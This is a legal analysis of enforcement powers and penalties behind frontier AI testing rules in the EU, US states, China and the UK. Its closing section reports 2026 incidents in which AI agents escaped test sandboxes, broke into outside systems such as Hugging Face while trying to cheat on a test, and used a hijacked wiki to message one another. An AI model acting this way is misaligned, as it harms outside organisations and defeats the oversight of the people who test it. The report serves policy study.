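# Enforcement powers and penalties behind frontier AI testing rules in the EU, US states, China and the UK

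## What the testing duties are and how a duty can be enforced

Frontier AI testing rules are laws and agreements under which developers of the most capable AI models check those models for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm and document or report what they find. Examples include giving expert-level help with making a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, and escaping the developer's control. The European Union and California have such rules in force. New York's begin on 1 January 2027, China applies older and broader rules to generative AI services, and the United Kingdom relies on agreements with developers. A testing duty is any duty under these rules or agreements, legal or voluntary. The consequences of breaking one depend on where the developer operates and which part of the duty it breaks.

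### Which models and companies the rules cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), of September 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. New York copied this definition.

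The EU's AI Act calls the category "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and sets a lower threshold. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to the category once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the EU's testing duty but outside both state laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in the category by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's officials have no such power, and the state's Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to the legislature for new definitions.

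The two states also set a revenue threshold. Most of the obligations fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The central obligation concerns the frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of one of the kinds described above.

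### What each regime asks for

**European Union.** Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

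**California.** SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments whenever it deploys a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of its models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

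**New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, imposes nearly the same requirements as California's law. The original version also required a yearly independent audit and banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed both provisions, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two states, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it is not yet binding, although developers have been able to register since 10 November.

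**China.** The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since 15 August 2023. They require providers of public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The assessment is mostly about what a service outputs, especially unlawful or politically sensitive content, and much less about weapons or loss of control.

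No UK statute requires developers to test their models. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models that developers agree to share with it. The news site AlgeriaTech describes these arrangements as "non-statutory but influential".

Providers can also demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing and adhering to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Providers may lawfully decline to sign, but they must then demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means.

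### Five ways to break a testing duty

A developer can fall short on testing in several ways, and a law may punish some of them but not others. The developer can fail to test at all, test but withhold the results, report something false, publish a framework and then not follow it, or refuse a regulator's request for documents or access to the model.

Failing to test is itself a breach only in regimes that order testing directly. The EU orders it directly, and the European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the Act's fining rule, covers any provider that "intentionally or negligently" infringed the provisions that apply to it. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe in a framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities, and then to do what it described, but does not order any particular test. A developer whose framework promises little testing therefore has to do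 little, unless the attorney general can persuade a court that the framework was too thin to comply with the law.

In California, a large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, or fails to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury. But the summaries it must publish cover assessments "conducted pursuant to" its framework, so an alarming result from an exploratory test outside the framework might never have to appear in them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to document its adversarial testing but does not itself require publication, so European regulators may learn a good deal that the public does not.

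SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. It excuses statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The EU's rule on "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information is broader in that a negligent omission can be enough to break it. But it probably applies to fewer kinds of statement, because the phrase appears in the same clause as the Commission's information requests (formal demands for documents or answers, with a deadline) and so fits a misleading reply to the regulator much better than a misleading blog post.

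The main new breach under the state laws is a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Leading developers published these frameworks voluntarily before SB 53. Now a large developer that departs from its framework is liable for that alone, even if the broken promise went beyond what the statute requires. This gives developers a reason to promise less. They may also amend the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The AI Act has no equivalent breach. Departing from the Code of Practice is not itself a finable act, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest proof of compliance, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

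The regimes differ most in how they treat a developer that refuses to provide information or access. In the EU, the Commission can fine the refusal itself without showing that the model is dangerous. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, mentions access to source code, model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. SB 53 contains no power to inspect a model or to demand documents beyond those it lists, so any such power has to come from other California law. SB 53 relies partly on insiders instead, by protecting employees responsible for assessing safety risks when they report violations to the attorney general. In the UK, a developer may decline to provide information or access.

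SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a basic transparency report and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and revenues of $400 million therefore has both duties but faces no penalty under the Act if it ignores them.

### The kinds of sanction and who imposes them

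An administrative fine is one that a regulator imposes by its own decision. For general-purpose models in the EU, that regulator is the Commission. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the Act's enforcement "hybrid" because national authorities share the work on AI systems generally, but the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

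A court imposes a civil penalty after a public authority sues. In California, only the attorney general can sue, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The European Commission can decide a case itself, subject to appeal by the provider, whereas a state attorney general has to persuade a judge before the company owes anything.

New York uses both routes. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs registration and incident reporting, and can itself impose penalties for certain failures involving registration disclosures and the fees that fund oversight, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The statute also calls these civil penalties, but they work like administrative fines. The department has broad rulemaking authority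 as well, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it could add duties without a new vote in the legislature.

A corrective order tells a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission "may request" such measures, but a provider that does not carry them out can be liable to a fine. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, before it has opened formal proceedings. For a developer about to release its main product, that may matter more than any fine. SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable power over a model. New York's Act forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the developer can meet that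 condition by completing the paperwork and paying the fees, even if the model is dangerous.

China's characteristic sanction is to suspend a service. Under the Interim Measures, the authorities can order a suspension without prior court approval if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious.

Publicity is formally the weakest sanction, but it is the only one available in every jurisdiction. In the UK, a developer that withholds a model from testing risks little besides its reputation and its relations with the government. New York will publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements, so the public will be able to see if one is missing. California has largely given up this sanction, because it exempts incident reports from its public records law and requires the state's annual summary of incidents to be anonymised and aggregated. Unless the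 developer or an employee speaks out, the public may first learn of a violation from a lawsuit.

Much enforcement will never reach any of these stages. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's preferred first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases that dialogue does not resolve.

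### Fixed caps and turnover-based caps

A penalty cap is the highest fine that the law allows. California and New York use fixed sums. The EU uses whichever is higher, a fixed sum or a share of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, and its formula shows how each type behaves. For a provider with annual turnover T, the cap is

max(€15 million, 0.03 × T).

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum of €15 million applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15%. Above €500 million, the cap is 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. If the EU had set only the fixed sum, the maximum fine would shrink as a share of turnover as a company grew, falling to 0.03% at a turnover of €50 billion.

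Turnover-based caps are weaker for fast-growing companies because they are calculated from the previous year's turnover. If a developer's revenue triples in a year, 3% of the old figure is only 1% of the new one. Turnover also includes everything the provider sells, so a company that earns most of its money from advertising or cloud computing faces a far higher cap than a specialist AI developer with an equally dangerous model.

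Total penalties can exceed a fixed cap if the cap applies to each violation. SB 53 sets its maximum per violation but does not define a single violation. If a developer skips a promised test on four models, a court might count one violation or four, so the maximum total penalty depends on that count as much as on the cap.

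## The EU AI Act: information requests, model access, withdrawal orders and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, require changes, ask for a model's withdrawal and impose fines. These powers are "exclusive" to the Commission, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, and a national authority that wants action against a provider has to ask the Commission to take it.

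The Act makes only two of the enforcement steps depend on an earlier one. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient, and the Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation. As the Act is worded, the Commission could ask for a model's withdrawal without first evaluating the model or requiring safeguards. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence, and most cases will probably go that way.

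### What can start a case

The AI Office can open an inquiry on its own initiative, but it will often depend on others to report problems. Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, can complain that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They have some of the model's technical documentation and know how the model behaves in use, but they also depend on the provider for their own product, which may make them slow to complain.

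People who work with a provider can report violations through a whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same announcement describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk at EU level. At least a simple majority of the panel must support an alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act.

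Members of the public have a weaker route to complain, because the Commission's general complaint tool covers AI systems but not the models they are built on. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a person could instead complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account and could then ask the Commission to act. It adds that this reading of the Act still needs to be confirmed in practice.

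### Requests for documents and information

The mildest formal power is the information request. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, including records of adversarial testing, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach first, so it can send the same questions to a whole industry. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the Commission's first requests went to more than 30 providers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

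A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also warn the provider about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request.

The Act sets no minimum time for a reply. A provider that needs longer can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. Lawyers can answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send. A provider could argue that the Commission does not need a particular document to assess compliance, but withholding it on that ground risks a fine, because failure to comply with a request is itself a reason for one.

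The main weakness of this power is that the Commission must rely on what the provider chooses to hand over. Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a developer's offices, search its computers or question its employees. If a provider's test revealed an alarming capability and the provider left it out of its answer, the Commission would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or from its own evaluation.

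### Evaluations with access to the model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model for two purposes. The Office may check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the provider's answers to information requests were insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of a model in the Act's top category, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Such an investigation requires neither an insufficient answer nor a breach of the rules. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

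The Act refers to access through APIs (the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Under these rules, the European Commission requests access through a formal decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, the access that the provider's own employees have, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. The decision may also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot satisfy it with a connection too slow for serious testing.

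Through an ordinary API, an evaluator can test a model only with its safeguards in place. Safety training and filters may stop the model from answering a question about a pathogen even though it is capable of answering. An evaluator with access to the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals and then measure what it can do, which is close to what a thief who stole the weights would do. The access must still be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Commission would find it hard to justify demanding the weights to check a copyright policy.

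The Commission can also require the provider to disable any logging that could record the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. A provider that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them, or prepare a defence before the Commission reached any findings. Disabling logs may be awkward for a company that relies on them for security, since it would normally monitor outsiders with access to the weights most closely. To address that risk, the regulation requires outside experts to follow security protocols and keep what they learn confidential.

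Those experts may be hard to find. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. That flexibility is probably unavoidable, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have been paid by the companies that build them, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel.

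A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end an appointment because of an objection only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria. The provider can also ask the EU courts to annul the decision requiring access, as a company can with any binding Commission decision addressed to it. Suing does not automatically suspend the decision, so in the meantime the provider has to grant access, persuade a judge to suspend it, or risk a fine.

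Even with full access to a model, the Commission still needs the provider's records to establish whether the provider tested it adequately before release. If a model was released in 2026, an evaluation in 2027 can establish only what it is capable of in 2027.

### Corrective measures, withdrawal and binding commitments

Under Article 93, the European Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, measures to reduce a systemic risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

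The compliance clause covers Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the testing duty. Articles 53 and 54 contain the duties on documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. Read literally, the clause does not allow the Commission to order a provider to carry out a test that it skipped. The Commission could still fine the provider for infringing Article 55, or evaluate the model itself. It might also argue that the general duty to cooperate with the Commission, which the Future of Life Institute locates in Article 53(3), includes running the missing test. That argument seems reasonable, but no court has ruled on it.

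The strictest condition applies to mitigation measures, which the Commission can require only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". An alarming news story or provider's test report would not be enough without an evaluation by the AI Office.

The Act sets no specific trigger for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The measure need only meet the general condition of being "necessary and appropriate", although the EU's principle of proportionality would make it hard to defend withdrawing a model over a minor gap in its paperwork. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting the product back or disabling its use, but it has no equivalent definitions for models. If customers reach a model only through the provider's servers, the provider can do both by switching off access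 in the EU. If the provider has published the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A model provider is entitled to a statement of the exact grounds for a measure and at least ten working days to comment before it takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent to wait for comments. Article 94 of the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, gives providers these and the other procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation.

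A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments to reduce that risk if the AI Office opens a structured dialogue before requesting a measure. The Commission may then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, in which companies offer remedies to settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the law. Commitments let the provider keep its model on the market and have some say over the safeguards, while the Commission gets a result in months without having to prove an infringement.

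The sanction for breaking a binding commitment is not entirely clear. The grounds for a fine include failure to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93, but this may not cover a commitment, because the provider offered it. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if a provider breaks its commitments. It would then probably have to prove the original infringement, which the settlement had allowed it to avoid.

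### How large a fine can be

Article 101 sets a single maximum for every kind of breach by a model provider. The European Commission may impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover for the previous financial year, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently did any of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
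- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Article 101 sets no lower maximum fine for obstruction, although some commentary describes one. Christoph writes that a provider that ignores an information request or refuses access faces at most 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The error may come from Article 99, which sets those figures for misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. Under Article 101, a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million for ignoring a request, compared with €200 million if the 1% maximum applied.

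Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for refusing to hand over records as for skipping required tests. If the maximum for refusal were a third as high, a provider whose records show that it released a model without the required tests might pay less by withholding the records. Actual fines for the two infringements could still differ, because the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate.

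The €15 million cap applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million, so it matters most for a new company with an advanced model and few customers. If the cap were based only on a percentage of turnover, it would be zero for a provider with no revenue.

Which duties fall under "the relevant provisions" is open to some interpretation. The Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that the phrase covers procedural duties as well as the substantive ones in Articles 53 and 55. One such procedural duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of the provider learning that it will. If that reading is correct, a developer could be fined for failing to report a large training run, even if it tested the resulting model properly.

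It is also uncertain whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group. Article 101 refers to providers and "their" turnover, whereas Article 99 uses "undertaking", which in EU competition law can mean a whole corporate group. A subsidiary that develops models could therefore argue that its parent's sales should not count. Christoph assumes that they do, and puts the maximum fine for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. The Commission would presumably agree, since a company could otherwise reduce its maximum fine by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

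Article 101 also does not settle whether the cap on fines applies once or separately to each violation when a provider skips its tests and then lies about them. The two violations are separate grounds for a fine, which might support separate fines. But the text sets one ceiling for all the grounds, and the provider would argue that the total cannot exceed 3%.

The Commission also has to show at least negligence, so a provider that used the best methods available and still missed a dangerous capability should not be liable. The science of testing is immature and experts often disagree about which tests are adequate, so negligence will be much harder to establish when a provider has chosen a weak test than when it has missed a deadline or refused access.

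### Whether the Commission can charge a daily penalty

A periodic penalty payment grows with each day or week that a company fails to comply. Regulators use it to end a refusal quickly, whereas a fine comes at the end of a case and punishes past conduct.

Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in the sentence about fixing the amount of a fine. The phrase looks like a leftover from drafting, because the sentence that gives the Commission its power covers only fines, and Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for periodic payments either. No provision sets a daily rate or a maximum, or specifies the conduct that would make such a payment due.

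The term "periodic penalty payments" appears again in the implementing regulation's articles on time limits. These articles set out how long the Commission has to impose or collect "fines or periodic penalty payments", but they do not authorise it to impose the periodic payments. They probably could not, because the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that allow it to lay down detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and creating a new penalty goes well beyond that.

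The Digital Omnibus on AI, a recent amendment to the Act, expanded the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems, meaning the products built on top of models. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Office can now carry out on-site inspections and impose periodic penalty payments. The Office's role covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions that include systems for law enforcement and the courts, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

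A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model would therefore often fall under the new powers, while the model itself remains subject to Articles 91 to 93 and 101. The AI Office might inspect the chatbot to obtain records about the model. It is unclear whether the law allows this, and a provider would have good reason to object if the Office used its powers over systems to enforce a duty that applies only to models.

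The best reading is that the Commission can impose fines, but not periodic payments, for breaches of the testing duty itself. It can increase the fine for a long refusal, but only up to the 3% cap. A provider that already expects to pay the maximum therefore faces no additional penalty under Article 101 for refusing for another month.

### From the opening of proceedings to the fine

The Commission can use all its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings signals that the Commission is considering a fine. The implementing regulation sets no deadline for finishing the case once proceedings are open.

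The European Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market before proceedings open, only if there is prima facie evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the only power that would clearly let it act within days of an announcement.

The Commission's power to order interim measures has a questionable legal basis. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention such measures, which appear only in the Commission's own implementing regulation. A provider could argue, as with periodic penalties, that a regulation about procedure cannot add a power to the Act. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency. The outcome would depend largely on whether the judges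 saw the power to block a model before any hearing as a procedural detail. It is also doubtful whether the Commission could fine a provider for disobeying an interim order, because Article 101 allows fines for failure to comply with measures requested "under Article 93", and an interim order might not count as one.

A provider may have as little as 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, which is a short time to answer a technical case that the Commission may have spent a year preparing. The provider can ask for longer, but the Commission may disregard any reply that arrives after the deadline. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that contain only evidence.

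The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not share the contents with the company that hired them. The provider's own engineers, who would be best placed to find a flaw in an evaluation, may therefore have to work from a redacted version. The file excludes internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel.

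The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Any step in its investigation, such as an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years. If a provider supplies misleading test results on 1 March 2027 and the Commission does nothing, the Commission's power to fine lapses on 1 March 2032. If it sends an information request about them in February 2030, it has until February 2035, and further steps could extend that to March 2037 at the latest. Time spent in litigation before the EU courts does not count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

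These limits are long for an industry that replaces its leading models every few months. They allow the Commission to punish a deception discovered long afterwards, when a former employee speaks out or a model turns out to have had a capability that its provider had denied. By then, a fine can do little to reduce the risk from that model.

A provider that appeals risks a higher fine, because the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount and can replace the Commission's figure with its own. Still, a company facing a fine of several hundred million euros has little reason not to appeal, and the case could take years.

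### Older models and unreleased models

According to the European Commission's FAQ on its guidelines, a model gets the extra time, until 2 August 2027, only if it first became available in the EU before 2 August 2025, whether by download, through an API or inside an application. A model released in the United States in June 2025 and in Europe that September does not qualify.

The extra year has little effect on frontier testing, because developers have since released more capable models that do not qualify for it. It mainly protects older models that businesses still use.

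The Act's duties apply once a company places a model on the EU market. A company can do that without releasing the model, for example by using it in internal processes that are essential to a service it offers to others. But a model used only for research inside a laboratory in California might fall outside the Act altogether. A developer could then avoid the EU's testing duty for as long as it kept its most capable model internal.

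The law is also unclear about breaches between August 2025 and August 2026, when the duties already applied to new models but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Commission can clearly act on a breach that continued past 2 August 2026. It is more doubtful whether it can penalise one that began and ended within that year, since EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties and Article 101 did not yet apply.

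### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Signing the Code of Practice changes how the European Commission checks a provider's compliance, but not the provider's legal duties or maximum fine. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that they will benefit from "increased trust". A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter. xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, can therefore rely on the Code for its testing duties but has to demonstrate compliance on copyright and transparency in another way.

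The European Commission also promised signatories leniency during the first year, which ended in August 2026. It said it would treat a signatory that had not fully implemented its commitments as acting in good faith, and would not reproach it for violating the Act.

Providers that have not signed the Code have to report how they intend to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission then judges whether their methods are adequate. These providers can also expect more numerous and more detailed information requests, according to Christoph, who names Meta as the most prominent company in this position. A large company can handle the additional paperwork. Uncertainty may be the greater disadvantage, because a signatory can check its testing against a published text, while other providers learn whether their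 approach was adequate only when the Commission responds.

The Future of Life Institute points out, however, that adhering to the Code creates no legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act. It also sees a danger in the Commission's approach. If the AI Office looks less closely at signatories, and most leading developers have signed, complaints from downstream providers and alerts from the scientific panel become more important for catching what the Office misses.

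When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider a provider's commitments under the Code and any binding commitments under Article 93, but the Act does not say that these should lower the fine. A signatory that followed the Code and still breached the Act has a good argument for leniency, and perhaps for a finding that it was not negligent. But if a signatory promised a particular test and then skipped it, its written commitment would help the Commission prove fault by showing that it knew the test was expected.

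## The EU's first information requests and the 2026 agent incidents

In the first four months after its powers took effect, the European Commission used only the mildest of them, the information request. It sent requests to more than 30 providers in late August 2026 and further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. By early December it had not opened formal proceedings against either of those two companies or fined them.

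The powers took effect during a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In tests, agents from several developers entered the systems of outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model at the testing stage.

### How the models reached outside systems

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability by giving it mock targets in an environment cut off from the internet. In 2026 that separation failed at several companies.

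OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models, including its flagship, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The models were trying to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The same month, Anthropic said that its models had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model apparently treated this as within the scope of the exercise.

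The incidents had different causes. Anthropic described a misconfigured test, and in August OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to Reuters. Misconfigured tests are ordinary engineering errors that careful checks can mostly prevent. A model that looks for its own way out is harder to guard against, because the developer has to foresee routes that the model may find first.

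Two earlier OpenAI incidents became widely known only in September. In the spring, agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it.

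The other incident involved RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had attacked it two months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site in May, but said it was only for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. Ruby Central, which runs the registry, suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). If OpenAI's agents uploaded those files, the company's claim that their tasks were harmless is hard to accept.

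### The requests of 24 August

Until 2 August the Commission could only ask the companies to cooperate. Its officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

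On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

The questions fell into two groups, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. On safety and security, the Commission asked how providers protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them, including against theft by people or other AI systems. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, how they follow up the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).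 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The second group covered compliance with copyright rules, including the public summary of training data that the Act requires.

The question about follow-up is the most relevant to the testing duty, because a developer can invite experts to test a model, publicise the testing and then ignore their recommendations without outsiders being able to tell.

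It is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions. Nemko Digital says the security requests went to selected developers of the most advanced models, separately from the copyright requests sent to more than 30 companies. Mätzler similarly says that only providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on the testing duty and the other duties in Article 55. Probably well below 30 companies, therefore, had to account for their testing.

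OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received these requests. Virkkunen said that the security requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the Commission's threat to recall models, reports that the August requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. There is a practical case for writing first to the companies the AI Office knew least about. But the Act's fine for misleading answers probably covers only replies to formal requests, so the two companies whose agents had caused the most alarm may have faced less legal risk when answering questions than the rest of the industry.

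### What a "simple request" requires

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". The term comes from EU competition law, where the Commission can seek information by simple request or by formal decision. A company can ignore a simple request without penalty, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. A formal decision obliges the company to reply, and the Commission can also fine it for not replying. The law firm Orrick (2024) notes that the Commission had previously used investigative powers of this kind only in competition law.

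The Commission has used the same two steps under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In March 2024 it asked Microsoft about risks from the generative AI features of its search engine Bing. Two months later it sent a legally binding request with a ten-day deadline, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024).

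The AI Act has only one kind of information request, and Article 101 makes no exception for those the Commission calls simple. A provider that ignored the August letter would therefore risk the same maximum fine as one that lied in reply. It could argue that the Commission had borrowed a term that companies associate with voluntary answers, which might reduce a fine but probably would not prevent it. The Commission would almost certainly send a reminder before imposing a fine.

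The form of the letter also affects whether a provider can challenge it in court. A simple request is probably not a binding decision that the EU courts could annul, so a provider that considered the questions excessive might have to refuse to answer and then contest any fine.

### The incident reports that OpenAI did and did not file

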